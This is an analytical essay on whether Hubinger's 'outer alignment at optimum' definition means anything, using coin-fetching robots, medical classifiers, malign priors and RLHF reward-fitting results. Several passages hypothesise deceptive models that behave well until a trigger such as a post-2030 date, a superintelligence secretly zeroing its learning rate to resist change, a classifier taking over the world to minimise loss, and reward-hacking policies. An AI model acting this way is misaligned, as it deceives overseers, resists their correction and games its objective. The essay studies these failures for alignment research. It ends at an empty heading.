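I think this defence costs too much, is the sort of thing a skeptic would say, and the skeptic would have a point.

Whether the coin reward counted as outer aligned would depend on which mazes customers happened to build, so nobody could know the answer until the last robot was scrapped. We also don't usually call a robot safe if it would have attacked its owner had she moved a chair. Hubinger's own account of intent alignment depends on the goal we can infer from a model's behaviour, and if a model behaves well in a million mazes, we can't tell from that behaviour whether its goal is good or hostile.

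Ngo also asked what "the data" could mean in reinforcement learning, where the world keeps changing. Hubinger answered that a larger description of the world could include these changes. But he conceded that the original reward function may not be well defined over the whole world, in which case he thought outer alignment starts "breaking down as a concept". For example, if a customer takes the robot to a beach and asks it to look for buried coins, there is no maze and no time limit, so the company's reward function may not assign any number to what the robot does.

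### The footnote on finite data

Hubinger had acknowledged the difficulty with finite data in January. His argument for imitative amplification relied on its optimum being HCH, the tree of people consulting people. In a footnote, he wrote that the optimum is exactly HCH only if the training data keep growing during training. He called the lack of good guarantees for finite datasets "certainly a problem", but one to be solved with inner alignment techniques, and he set it aside.

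After training on ten million questions, a model has zero loss if it answers all of them as HCH would, even if it lies in answer to every other question. Adding another question to the training set rules out some models that lie, but the training data are still finite, so others remain optimal no matter how many questions are added.

In the thread *Is “outer alignment” meant to be applicable in the general case?*, Hubinger treated the problem as one of inner alignment. He used "outer alignment" for work on the objective, the loss function and the environment, and "inner alignment" for work on inductive biases, architecture and the optimization procedure. He noted that this usage is broader than the 2019 definition. The broader usage is needed because the 2019 definition doesn't count the table-reading robot's failure as an inner alignment failure. If the footnote also kept it from being an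 outer alignment failure, it would be neither.

With the footnote, the definition avoids the proof's conclusion, but only because it now applies to a different loss. The loss that training computes, an average over finite data, still isn't outer aligned. An idealized loss over unlimited data might be, though nobody can compute it. Calling that loss outer aligned may still be informative, since a reward for ramming heaters would fail the definition even with unlimited data. But it implies nothing about a trained model without evidence that the model will behave on new inputs as it did on the training data.

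A commenter on *Prediction can be Outer Aligned at Optimum* reached a conclusion about systems that predict data. If outer alignment means performing well on whatever the system will actually face, then a predictive loss is almost trivially outer aligned, and the whole problem of predicting well becomes an inner alignment problem.

### Testing the model instead of the loss

In *Alignment via Generalization*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) start from the part that the footnote sets aside. They replace the single loss with a large collection of requirements, each with a loss function, a source of examples and a maximum acceptable loss. For a self-driving car, one requirement might be to imitate human drivers on ordinary roads, and another to avoid collisions in hazardous situations. Developers train on some requirements, then test the finished model on others drawn at random from the same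 collection.

The quantity they estimate is the gap between the model's violations on the whole collection and its violations on the training requirements. A violation is the amount by which the loss exceeds the acceptable level, squared, with all losses and levels between 0 and 1. To estimate the gap to within ε with probability at least 1 − δ, their simplest method draws N requirements from the whole collection and N from the training set, with k new examples for each, where

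N = 8 × log(4/δ) / ε², and k = 1/ε, both rounded up

For an error of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence, N is 3,506 and k is 10, for a total of 70,120 examples. The calculation doesn't depend on how many functions the network could have computed, because the developers fix the model before drawing the test requirements.

This avoids the proof because it concerns one model instead of all optimal ones. Developers would probably catch a hostile twin that violates many requirements, even if its training loss were perfect. But a twin that completely violates 5% of the requirements and satisfies the others raises the average by only 0.05, which is within the margin of error in this example. A twin that fails only in a situation missing from the collection would pass no matter how many examples they drew. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave open how to choose requirements that capture what people want,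 and when a model trained on some of them will satisfy the rest.

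## Does assuming unlimited data leave only one optimal behaviour?

The finite-data proof needs at least one input that the loss doesn't score. Hubinger's November 2020 definition assumes unlimited data, which is meant to leave no such input, so the proof would not apply. In the best case, only one function then reaches the minimum.

### The best case

Suppose the loss is an average over inputs:

L(M) = the sum over all x of p(x) × ℓ(x, M(x))

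Here p(x) is the frequency of the input x, and ℓ(x, a) is the loss for giving the answer a to it. The argument needs three assumptions:

- Every input has a frequency above zero.
- On every input, one answer has a lower loss than all the others. Call this answer f*(x).
- The class of models contains the function f*.

Any function M other than f* gives a different answer on at least one input, x₀, where its loss is higher than that of f* by some amount g. On every other input, its loss is at least as high as that of f*. M's average loss is therefore higher by at least p(x₀) × g, so f* is the only optimal function.

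This rules out the hostile twin. If there are 10³⁰ equally frequent mazes and the twin fetches the coin in all but one of them, its average loss is 10⁻³⁰ instead of 0. No experiment could measure that difference, but it excludes the twin because the definition covers only models at the exact minimum.

Many settings of the weights may still compute f*, but they all give the same output for every input. Under a definition that treats models as functions, either all of them are aligned or none is. A critic of the definition therefore has to find optimal solutions that behave differently, not just many optimal weight settings.

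A unique optimum can still be a bad one. If a robot is rewarded through a camera that scores printed pictures of coins higher than real coins, its only optimal policy may be to hold up a picture. A unique optimum does give us something specific to evaluate, which is the role HCH was meant to play for imitative amplification.

Assuming one best answer is more reasonable than it looks, at least for models that output probabilities. If "table" and "shelf" are equally likely to come next, the expected cross-entropy loss is lowest only when the model gives each a probability of one half. Giving them 0.6 and 0.4 instead raises the expected loss from 0.693 to 0.714.

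The third assumption matters for small models. A robot with no camera has to make the same turn in every maze, so it can't compute f*. If half the coins are on the left and half on the right, "always left" and "always right" both have a loss of 0.5, and more data won't break the tie.

### Whose frequencies?

In *“Inner Alignment Failures” Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures* (2020), the alignment researcher John Wentworth discussed the first assumption. He argued that if training finds the optimum, any failure of good behaviour to carry over from training to deployment is an outer alignment failure.

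Wentworth's main example treats evolution as a training process that selected humans for reproductive fitness. The ancestral environment contained no birth control pills, so wanting them didn't reduce fitness, and even a perfectly fit human might have wanted them. Wentworth counts this as an outer failure because fitness in the ancestral environment is a poor proxy for fitness in the modern one. Masturbation was already possible in the ancestral environment and presumably wasted some effort. He counts it as an inner failure because a fitter human wouldn't have done it.

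In the general argument, a policy is optimal if it maximizes expected reward over the training distribution. If a trained policy misbehaves, either it is optimal, so the objective has a misaligned optimum, or it isn't, so training didn't reach an optimum. The company's coin reward fails by this standard, and would still fail with unlimited mazes that all had the coin on the right.

Hubinger replied that he had meant an expectation over all the data, including deployment data. A defender of his definition went further and said that every possible input appears during training. Wentworth answered that the optimum could still depend on how much of the data comes from each source, since the training distribution might supply 25% of it or 98%. The share from deployment could even shrink towards zero as the data grow, in which case the limit is the optimum for the training distribution.

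Hubinger didn't think the mix of data mattered in supervised learning, where a model with perfect loss has to be correct on every data point, however rare. The uniqueness argument supports this, since f*(x) is the best answer to x whatever p(x) is. But the argument depends on each input having a fixed loss for each answer, and Wentworth pointed out that identical inputs can have different labels.

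He gave the example of a model that predicts from an MRI scan whether the patient has cancer. A scan contains so many numbers that a real dataset will probably never include the same image twice, so a model can fit every label. With unlimited data, images would repeat, and some would come both from patients with cancer and from patients without it, because a scan doesn't contain enough information to determine whether the patient has cancer.

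Suppose that, among patients with one particular image, 70% have cancer at the research hospital that supplies the training data and 20% have it at the clinics that will use the model. The optimum then depends on how the two groups are mixed:

| Share of these patients from the hospital | Share with cancer in the mixture | Best yes-or-no answer | Best probability of cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 70% | Cancer | 0.70 |
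| 98% | 69% | Cancer | 0.69 |
| 25% | 32.5% | No cancer | 0.325 |
| 0% | 20% | No cancer | 0.20 |

Every row has unlimited data and a unique optimum. The best yes-or-no answer changes to "cancer" when the hospital's share passes 60%, but that answer would be wrong for about 80% of the clinics' patients with this image. So whether the optimal model is any good can depend on the mixture, which "unlimited data" doesn't specify.

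Reading Hubinger's footnote literally doesn't help either. It requires optimal loss on every data point the model ever encounters. If that means the lowest loss each patient's own label allows, no function of the image can satisfy it, because the model would have to say "cancer" for some patients and "no cancer" for others with identical scans. The definition would therefore be vacuous for this task. If it means the lowest average loss, someone has to specify the frequencies used to compute that average.

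Labelling each scan with the name of the hospital or clinic would solve this problem, because the two groups would then be different inputs with different best answers. But Wentworth thought such problems were common, because real networks treat many different images as if they were the same. His point applies to any definition restricted to networks that developers could actually train, but not to one that ranges over all functions, since some function can always tell two different images apart.

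Wentworth suggested evaluating models on the deployment distribution instead. This picks out the last row of the table and gives the clinics the model they need. A loss function can then be outer aligned for one customer but not another, or stop being outer aligned when a clinic's patients change.

Another commenter saw a problem with whichever distribution Hubinger chose. Suppose a robot's reward function gives 100 points for walking into lava, but no training environment contains lava. If only the training distribution counts, both the reward function and a robot that walks into lava whenever it can are considered aligned. If every possible distribution counts, showing that a reward function is outer aligned requires considering every situation that could arise.

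### Deception with unlimited data

A deceptive model behaves well in training so that people will deploy it, then pursues something else. Hubinger argued from his version of the definition that deception is never an outer alignment failure, because such a model "has to defect on some data point".

Suppose a model answers honestly until it sees a date after 2030 and lies from then on. Data from every period of its use would include questions with later dates. The model's lies would raise its loss, so it wouldn't be optimal.

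Wentworth objected that the defection might be rare in training and common in deployment, so a model could earn a high training reward and then behave badly. This is a serious worry about real training, but Hubinger requires the exact optimum. If the model lies about one question in a billion, with a loss of 1 each time, its average loss is 10⁻⁹ above the minimum, so it is excluded.

Even with unlimited data, the loss rules out lying only if two conditions hold. First, it must score the lie as worse than the honest answer, so a grader who can't recognize the lie provides no protection. Second, the model must encounter an occasion to lie. A model that would lie only in a situation that never arises has optimal loss on everything it encounters, like the robot that memorized a million mazes.

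Wentworth reached the opposite conclusion on his own reading. He argued that if training optimizes perfectly and still produces a deceptive model, that model was optimal on the training distribution, so the objective is at fault. The two men classified the same model differently because they averaged over different data.

### Ties in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, there is often more than one optimal policy. Suppose the company's robot has 60 seconds to reach the coin. One policy goes straight to the coin and arrives after 10 seconds. Another knocks over a vase on the way and arrives after 20 seconds, but earns the same reward of 1.

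Unlimited data doesn't break this tie. Even if the company trained the robot in every possible house, with every arrangement of coins and vases, a policy that knocks over every vase within reach would still be optimal as long as it got to the coin in time. So if people care about their vases, the coin reward isn't outer aligned at optimum.

A penalty of 0.01 per second would break this tie by making the rewards 0.90 and 0.80, but other ties would remain. In an open room where the coin is five squares to the right of the robot and five squares up, there are 252 shortest routes with the same reward, even though one may cross a freshly painted floor. The company could add terms to the reward until a single route was best, but then the optimum would depend on those terms, and the company would have to get them right too.

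A policy also has to specify what the robot would do in places it never goes. Suppose the coin is always in the left-hand corridor, so an optimal robot never enters the right-hand one. If the right-hand corridor has 20 squares with four possible moves in each, there are 4²⁰, or about a trillion, ways to complete the policy without changing the reward. The differences between them matter only if the robot ends up in that corridor, for example because a customer puts it there.

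A stricter standard requires the policy to be optimal from every possible starting point. This rules out policies that would waste time in the right-hand corridor, but still allows any choice between equally short routes. Although the highest reward obtainable from each square is unique, more than one move may lead to it.

In his footnote, Hubinger treats reinforcement learning separately, asking for the optimal policy on "the actual MDP that it experiences". An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a model of the world in which what happens next depends only on the current state and the action taken. The word "experiences" causes difficulty because what a robot experiences depends on its policy.

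Suppose one coin appears each day in the hall of a house and ten appear in the cellar, and a robot has time to search only one of the two. A robot that never goes down to the cellar collects every coin it ever encounters. Its policy is optimal if its MDP is the part of the house it has seen, but not if the MDP is the whole house, because it could have earned ten coins a day instead of one. That comparison requires knowing what the robot would have found in the cellar. Hubinger rejected Ngo's phrase "could ever encounter" partly because it relied on a counterfactual, but he seems to need one anyway in reinforcement learning.

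One could try to remove the dependence on the policy by assuming infinite exploration, in which the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. Proofs that simple reinforcement learning algorithms find an optimal policy typically assume this. The world would have to return to each state infinitely often, which makes sense in a simulated maze that a programmer can reset. The assumption has no clear meaning in a real house, where the furniture and the people change and a robot that rams the gas heater may not get to try again.

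Turner adds a reason why an endless stream of rewards might not shape a capable agent. In his view, rewards matter because each one changes the network a little. A superintelligent system could secretly set its own learning rate to zero to avoid being changed, and later rewards would have no effect. He concludes that a loss function's outputs probably don't matter in some late stages of training, or anywhere in deployment. He is therefore more interested in what a model learns from the early data than in the policy optimal over all the data.

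### Models with the same outputs and different side effects

Two models that give identical answers to every possible input may still differ in what else they do. In January 2020 a reader called Ofer described a model M′ that breaks into the operating system and then gives the same answers as an optimal model M. M′ might also commit what Ofer called mind crimes, computations that mistreat simulated minds. Ofer concluded that no loss function with an optimum is outer aligned, but later added that this may be false for losses that depend on something besides the output.

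Unlimited data does not help here, because M and M′ already agree on all of it. Ofer's argument also applies to the multiple weight settings, which "behave identically" only if behaviour means the official output. Two programs that compute the same function can take different amounts of time, use different amounts of power or send different messages over a network.

How much this matters depends on the kind of model. An ordinary layered network performs the same multiplications and additions whatever its weights are, so it has little opportunity to do anything besides compute its output. Arbitrary computer programs have many such opportunities, as do agents that write and run code.

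Hubinger proposed fixing this by counting every output channel as part of the function. He repeated the proposal in the later argument over deception, saying that the output could be defined to include "stuff like that".

Counting a model's side effects as part of its output doesn't by itself restore a unique optimum. Suppose the output now consists of the model's answer and the number of messages it sends over the network, while the loss still depends only on the answer. If the right answer is 6, the outputs "6, and no messages" and "6, and a million messages" have the same loss. Two models that differ only in how many messages they send used to count as the same function, and now they count as different functions with equal loss. To break every such tie, the loss would have to rank every effect of running the model, including effects that nobody has thought of.

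Including every channel may also change which model is optimal. Rohin Shah made this point in a discussion with Lukas Finnveden, who wrote *Prediction can be Outer Aligned at Optimum*. A classifier that could act on the world through some side channel would minimize its loss by taking over the world and then feeding itself inputs whose labels it already knew. Its loss would be zero, but it would clearly be misaligned.

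Finnveden prefers to leave side channels out of the definition. Otherwise any model with a powerful side channel would count as misaligned, even if its training didn't encourage it to use that channel, and he suspects that supervised learning normally doesn't encourage this. He would treat side channels as a separate safety problem. This keeps the optimum simple, but it means that a loss can count as "outer aligned" and still be compatible with Ofer's M′.

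### Is a perfect predictor safe?

Hubinger doubted that microscope AI was outer aligned, because ideal prediction would use the universal prior, which may be malign. Mark Xu's essay *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* explains why agents simulated by programs in that prior might want to shape its predictions. If their universe has simple physics, they could work out that their behaviour contributes to the prior. They would then have a reason to use the prior to influence decisions elsewhere, such as which program somebody runs next.

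Finnveden's first answer is that everything is a form of prediction. Imitating a person, for example, means predicting what the person will do and then doing it. So if prediction is misaligned at the optimum, imitation is too, including imitative amplification, the scheme Hubinger favours.

He then argues that neither is. There are many universal priors, one for each programming language that can express every program, and they make different predictions. Hubinger's definition requires the best possible performance on the data the model actually encounters, and a prior whose simulated inhabitants distort its predictions to gain power doesn't achieve that. This applies the uniqueness argument to prediction, since a model that answers every scientific question correctly can't work against us without changing an answer and making it wrong.

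Shah strongly agreed that malign priors are an inner alignment problem and gave a simpler reason. He said that using the universal prior is a way of learning, whereas outer alignment at optimum concerns the end point of learning, and that with infinite data this way of learning isn't malign in the usual sense, whichever programming language defines the prior.

Behaviour in the limit of unlimited data can be reassuring even when behaviour before it is not. Suppose only two programs fit the data so far. One is honest and takes 110 bits. The other takes 100 bits, and its inhabitants predict honestly until a moment they choose. The prior gives the shorter program 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as much weight, and a million correct predictions by both leave that ratio unchanged. When the programs first disagree, the predictor gives the truth a probability of only 1 in 1,025, a loss of about 6.9. The malign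 program's error eliminates it, and the predictor relies on the honest one from then on.

A single loss of 6.9 adds nothing to the average loss over infinitely many predictions. But if people acted on the false prediction, it might already have caused harm. Shah similarly argued that malign agents might take over after a finite amount of data, which would make the infinite limit irrelevant.

The limit may also be a poor guide to predictors that anyone could build. Critics object that the universal prior depends on an arbitrary choice of machine and that no computer can calculate it. The standard replies are that different priors converge as the data grow and that computable approximations exist. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) argues that these replies are in tension, because the approximations don't always converge. So two computable predictors may not come to agree, even with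 unlimited data.

### Predictions that change the answer

Finnveden makes an exception for predictions that affect what they predict. Suppose a model announces whether there will be a run on a bank, and depositors believe it. Either announcement would come true 99% of the time, so both are optimal, though the depositors would much prefer the announcement of no run. Hubinger's definition requires checking every combination of optimal predictions, including, in this case, one that ruins the bank.

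Breaking the tie can make matters worse. If the announcement of no run comes true only 97% of the time, because a few depositors panic anyway, the unique optimal prediction is the one that causes a run. More generally, Finnveden notes that a model might get the lowest loss by making predictions that lead us to make the world more predictable, and that human extinction would make the world quite predictable.

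A similar problem arises when answers affect later questions. Finnveden imagines a training procedure that always penalizes the label X slightly but then gives the model ten easy questions. Say the penalty is 1 and each easy question has a loss 0.2 lower than an ordinary one. Choosing X adds 1 to the loss now and reduces later losses by 2, so it lowers the total loss over the model's lifetime even though it is never the best answer to the current question.

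Finnveden thinks "optimal" should mean answering each question correctly, because he expects ordinary supervised training to push a network away from X whenever the network chooses it. Shah tended to agree for plain stochastic gradient descent, although he wouldn't have been surprised to be wrong. He noted that developers often add an outer loop that compares whole training runs and keeps the best settings, which could favour defining "optimal" by total loss instead. The uniqueness argument assumes a fixed set of inputs, so it doesn't show which meaning is right.

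### What is optimal prediction?

Even where predictions don't change anything, someone has to say what the correct predictions are. For chess, a program can check who won. For images that people label, one can ask what the labeller would have said about a new image. Neither method works for a model such as GPT-3, which learned from a large amount of internet text. The text covers only a tiny part of the prompts someone might type, and there is no labeller to consult about the rest.

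Finnveden considers several ways to extend the text into a full distribution. One is to condition a universal prior on the training data. He rejects this because it brings back the malign prior, and almost nothing would then be outer aligned. Another is to generalize as humans would if they became very good at predicting the text, but he wants a definition that still applies to systems far beyond human ability.

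His most developed proposal uses quantum randomness. He considers all the ways the world could have gone since some past moment, such as the creation of the internet, and keeps only the worlds that in 2020 contained a model with GPT-3's architecture and exactly its training data. In most of those worlds, the researchers would have held back some text for testing. He defines optimal performance by the distribution of all this held-back text, giving more weight to likelier worlds.

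This gives a definite answer for most prompts, and Finnveden thinks the results are sensible, but he is wary of how contrived it is. He also worries about prompts that would almost never occur in such text, like one containing the factors of a famously large number that nobody in 2020 knew how to factor. The few worlds where that prompt did occur might be very strange, and the optimal model would have to predict what people write there.

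Shah doubted that there was a good way to define optimal performance at all, and he thought choosing the distribution was especially hard. He was also less confident about proposals that use prediction to advance science. He said that if the loss function amounts to "do the best possible science", the literally optimal behaviour would be to take over the world to get more computers, robots and laboratories.

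Finnveden answered with the example of an image classifier, which surely has no such goals and whose optimum is just to give the true label. Shah asked whether its loss would still be outer aligned if someone swapped the labels for dogs and cats, or labelled humans as gorillas. He found the concept meaningless if the answer is yes both times. If the answer is no, he said, the original loss isn't outer aligned either, because someone could presumably improve its categories too. Finnveden was willing to call the bad classifier aligned but less useful than a good one, though he had some sympathy for the view that neither is the sort of thing that can be aligned.

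The commenter who had called predictive losses almost trivially outer aligned also tried out a more radical reply, that prediction isn't a well-defined target. Defining an expected loss to minimize requires a prior, meaning a set of probabilities for the possible answers, as well as a formula for scoring predictions.

Suppose a model is given the numbers 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 and has to predict the next one. If each number doubles the last, the next is 32. If the nth number is the most regions a circle can be divided into by drawing straight lines between n points on its edge, the next is 31. With the same data and the same squared-error loss, the best prediction is 31.9 if doubling has a 90% probability and 31.5 if it has a 50% probability.

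Unlimited data would include the sixth number, so no prior would be needed. Without unlimited data, the commenter argued, the proper question is whether a particular loss together with a particular prior is outer aligned. A malign prior would then make the target itself misaligned. To count as outer aligned, the target would have to discourage mesa-optimizers (trained models that search for ways to achieve objectives of their own), which was supposed to be the job of inner alignment.

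## Does alignment at the optimum say anything about models that fall short of it?

With unlimited data and a single best answer to every input, only one function reaches the minimum loss, but a nearly identical hostile model can come within 10⁻³⁰ of it. Real training stops much further from the minimum than that. To be useful in practice, alignment at the optimum has to imply something about models that are only close to it.

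### One maze in a million

Suppose one maze in a million contains a leaking gas heater. Robot A fetches the coin in every maze. Robot B does the same, except that it rams the leaking heater and burns the house down, which adds one unit of loss. Robot C never harms anything, but it misses the coin in one maze in a thousand.

A's average loss is 0, B's is 0.000001 and C's is 0.001. Requiring the exact optimum excludes B, but any tolerance loose enough to admit the clumsy robot C also admits B. A developer choosing between B and C by loss would choose B. A test on 10,000 mazes has about a 1% chance of including a leaking heater. The company would need about three million mazes for a 95% chance.

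Being near the optimum limits how often a model causes catastrophes. Suppose a model's average loss is within ε of what it would be if the model took the best action on every input, and each catastrophe adds at least c to the loss compared with the best action. Then the model causes a catastrophe on at most a fraction ε/c of inputs. With ε = 0.001 and c = 1, that is one in a thousand. If the company's robots run a million mazes a day, the bound allows a thousand catastrophes a day, while B burns down one house a day. The bound also assumes that leaking heaters are as rare in use as in the inputs over which the loss is averaged, which fails if the robot can bring about a leak.

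If there are finitely many functions and the loss is outer aligned at optimum, some tolerance is small enough to exclude every misaligned function. Each misaligned function misses the minimum by some amount, and the smallest of these amounts is a safety margin. But the definition doesn't limit how small the margin can be, so it could be 10⁻³⁰. With infinitely many inputs, there may be no margin. For example, if the inputs have frequencies 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, a model that does something terrible only on the nth input misses the optimum by 2⁻ⁿ, so every tolerance above zero admits a misaligned model.

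### Heavier penalties and the worst case

The company could set the penalty for a fire at a million units instead of one, or score each robot on its performance in its worst maze instead of its average performance.

| Robot | Average loss | Average, fire costs a million | Worst maze | Worst maze, fire costs a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, always fetches the coin | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, burns one house in a million | 0.000001 | 1 | 1 | 1,000,000 |
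| C, misses one coin in a thousand | 0.001 | 0.001 | 1 | 1 |

The heavier penalty ranks the robots correctly, and a tolerance of 0.001 now limits fires to one maze in a billion. But the company has to know to penalize fires, and the penalty only affects training if a leaking heater appears in the training mazes. About 90% of training sets of 100,000 random mazes contain no leaking heaters, and on those sets B's training loss is exactly 0 however large the penalty is. If someone at the company has thought of leaking heaters, deliberately adding mazes that contain them would solve this.

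Judging each robot by its worst maze removes the dependence on frequencies, so B's failures count even if they are rare. With a penalty of one unit, however, this standard can't distinguish a fire from a missed coin. It also fails if a single maze has its coin walled in, because every robot then has a worst-case loss of at least 1, and B becomes optimal along with all the others. Subtracting the best achievable loss in each maze fixes that problem, but the company has to know what that loss is. The company also can't estimate a maximum by sampling, because the worst maze may be one it never tried.

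### Testing the Goodhart argument

Hubinger's Goodhart argument relied on the relationship between the measure and the goal being known to hold at the extreme.

Alignment at the optimum doesn't establish that today's models, or any between them and the optimum, are aligned. Suppose the camera recognizes a real coin 95% of the time, a printed picture 99% of the time, and a real coin that the robot has polished every time. The optimum is then to fetch coins and polish them, with a loss of 0, so the loss is outer aligned at optimum. A weak algorithm still produces a robot that fetches unpolished coins, with a loss of 0.05. A better one produces a robot that holds up pictures, with a loss of 0.01, which is an extremal Goodhart failure even though the optimum is aligned. Only an algorithm that gets below 0.01 is sure to avoid the pictures.

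Hubinger expected the other two versions to remain possible before the optimum, through models that pursue a proxy and models that deceive. Both kinds of model can come very close to the optimum. If the coin is at the right-hand end of all but one maze in a million, a model that always goes right misses the optimum by at most a millionth, and so does a deceptive robot that waits for an equally rare opportunity. Placing coins at random in 2% of CoinRun levels was enough to make agents go for the coin far more often, so training can respond to a difference of that size, though it may never respond to a difference of a millionth.

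Errors in the measure can also become more important as selection gets stronger. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) analyses how a measure relates to a goal among the models that score highest on the measure. If extreme errors are common enough relative to extreme successes, the relationship weakens until further optimization is useless. If they are more common still, the relationship reverses and further optimization does harm. For example, if the true value of a model rarely exceeds 10 but one model in a million has an error of 1,000 in its favour, the highest scores will mostly belong to models with large errors.

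Alignment at the optimum makes Goodhart failures less likely in practice only if the safety margin is wide or training is unlikely to stop at one of the bad models in between.

### Small errors in the reward

A reward function can also be slightly wrong, so that training aims at the optimum of a function close to the intended one. How much harm a slight error can do depends on how we measure the size of the error.

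If the reward is wrong by at most δ in every situation, the loss from optimizing it is bounded. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) restates a standard result for rewards discounted by a factor γ per step: the highest obtainable value changes by at most δ/(1 − γ). The value of any fixed policy also changes by at most this amount. A policy that is optimal for the wrong reward therefore loses at most 2δ/(1 − γ) under the right one, because the wrong reward can overvalue that policy by up to δ/(1 − γ) and undervalue the best policy by as much. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, this bound is 2.

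The policy can change abruptly even when its value doesn't. Xu shows that this happens when several actions tie for best. If the straight route to the coin and the route through the vase both earn 1, an accidental bonus of 0.001 for the second makes breaking the vase the only optimal behaviour. A bonus for randomness, called entropy regularization, makes the policy change smoothly with the reward, but the robot still breaks the vase about half the time. Entropy regularization also gives every action some probability. If the robot picks actions with probability proportional to e^(value/0.1), it takes an action worth 1 less than the best about once for every 22,000 times it takes the best one.

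A weaker requirement than a small loss of value is that improving the proxy reward never lowers the true reward. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a pair of reward functions that meets this requirement unhackable. They proved that, in a world with finitely many states and actions, two reward functions are unhackable over all policies only if they rank the policies identically or one of them is indifferent between all policies. The same result holds for the set of all policies within ε of the proxy's optimum, for any ε above zero.

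Their example of a cleaning robot shows why. The owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen at 1 each, but the proxy leaves out the kitchen. This omission is harmless in their sense if the robot either always or never cleans a given room, but not if it can choose at random whether to clean. One policy always cleans the attic and bedroom and never the kitchen, for a proxy reward of 2 and a true reward of 2. Another always cleans the bedroom and kitchen but skips the attic 1% of the time, for a proxy reward of 1.99 and a true reward of 2.99. Both are within 0.01 of the proxy's optimum, but the policy with the higher proxy reward has the lower true reward.

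This comes close to bringing back the condition L = −aU + b, which Hubinger had set aside as nearly impossible to achieve. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the unhackability standard clearly too restrictive, and Skalse and colleagues call it arguably too strict. A loss function fails the standard if it misranks a single pair of policies, even if the two differ only slightly and training would never move from the better one to the worse.

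### Treating means as ends

People often want something only because it leads to something else. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, studied the error of rewarding such a means as well as the end.

Their example has three states. The common state gives a reward of 0, the instrumental goal gives −1, and the terminal goal gives a large reward M. At each step in the common state, an agent that tries to leave has a small probability ε of reaching the instrumental goal. From there it can stay or move to the terminal goal, and from the terminal goal it returns to the common state. The objective is to maximize average reward per step.

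Suppose M = 100 and ε = 0.01. An agent that always moves on earns about 0.97 per step, the best possible, and one that stays at the instrumental goal forever earns −1, the worst possible. Now suppose the proxy gives the instrumental goal a reward of 5 instead of −1. Under the proxy, staying there earns 5 per step, while always moving on earns only about 1.03, because the agent spends nearly all its time waiting in the common state. The optimal policy under the proxy is therefore the worst policy under the true reward.

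Marklund and colleagues say that a proxy conflates reward and value to degree β if, apart from its scale and a constant, it equals

(1 − β) × reward + β × value

where the value of a state measures how much reward an optimal agent can expect from there on, relative to its long-run average. In the example, the instrumental goal is worth almost as much as the terminal goal by this measure, since one leads straight to the other. A β of just over 2% is enough to make staying optimal. Their first theorem generalizes this. For any fixed degree of conflation above zero, however small, if M is large enough and ε small enough, every policy that maximizes the proxy earns −1.

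The theorem is consistent with the limit on damage from small errors. At β = 3%, the proxy's reward for the instrumental goal is off by nearly 3, which is small compared with a reward of 100 but large compared with the 0.97 per step that an agent can actually earn. Developers who judged the error against the range of rewards would badly underestimate it.

The other two theorems concern rewards learned from people's choices. Suppose people compare pairs of moves from the same state and tend to choose the one that leads to the higher-value state. The usual method fits a reward function to these choices as if people cared only about immediate reward. With unlimited data, and comparisons that link all the states, the function with the lowest possible loss is the value function plus a constant. In the three-state example, the optimal policy for this learned reward again earns −1, for any ε between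 0 and 1 and any M above a threshold, which is about 1.01 when ε = 0.01. The learned reward exactly minimizes its training loss, so the failure comes from the loss's built-in assumption that people care only about immediate reward.

Marklund and colleagues proved the results about bad policies only for this example, and they expect their definition of conflation to be too restrictive for real settings. However, they point to an agent that Ibarz and colleagues trained in 2018 on the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. Its learned reward function rewarded climbing a ladder on the way to a key, and the agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely.

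### Low error on the data, poor policy

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and developers fit a reward function to the comparisons and then train the model on it. Even when the fitting method's assumptions about people are correct, a reward function with low error on the data doesn't guarantee a good policy.

Suppose the data on the coin robot contain a million actions, and one of them is burning down a house. The learned reward correctly gives 1 for fetching the coin but mistakenly gives 1.1 for the fire, which should get 0. Its mean squared error is 0.00000121. A policy that maximizes this reward burns down a house every time, even though the fire was only one action in a million in the data. Robot B in the earlier example met a leaking heater only by chance, whereas this policy selects the action whose reward is wrong.

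*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) proves that this kind of failure can persist as the data grow. The paper assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of d known features and that the probability of people choosing the better answer follows a standard logistic formula. With n comparisons, the error of the fitted weights shrinks roughly like √(d/n) when measured mainly in the directions the comparisons cover. But in one problem with four actions, the policy that maximizes the fitted reward falls short of the best policy's true reward by at least 0.1 on average, for every n above 1.

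Their remedy changes how the policy uses the reward. A pessimistic policy maximizes the lowest reward among all the reward functions that are plausible given the data, which penalizes actions that the data rarely cover. In the same four-action problem, its shortfall shrinks like 1/√n. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) gives a numerical example in which the error in the estimated reward falls as the sample grows, while the shortfall of the policy that maximizes that estimate stays constant.

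Good coverage of the possible actions restores the link between error and policy. Suppose that neither the learned policy nor the best one takes any action more than C times as often as the data do. A standard argument then gives

shortfall ≤ 2 × √(C × mean squared error)

For the robot that burns houses, C is a million and the bound on the shortfall is 2.2, which is too loose to be useful when rewards differ by 1. If C were 10 and the error were the same, the shortfall would be at most 0.007.

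The choice of loss for the reward function also matters. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares fitting individual rewards with fitting the differences between rewards for the same prompt. Suppose two answers to a prompt have true rewards of 10 and 11, and the class of reward functions being fitted contains only two. One gives the answers 0 and 1, and the other gives them 10.6 and 10.4. The second has a far lower squared error on individual rewards but ranks the worse answer higher, while the first gets the difference exactly right. Lee and colleagues proved that fitting differences removes this kind of error when the true reward equals a function in the class plus a term that depends only on the prompt. For linear reward functions, neither method is always better, because differences can be harder to estimate.

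### Stopping before a bad optimum

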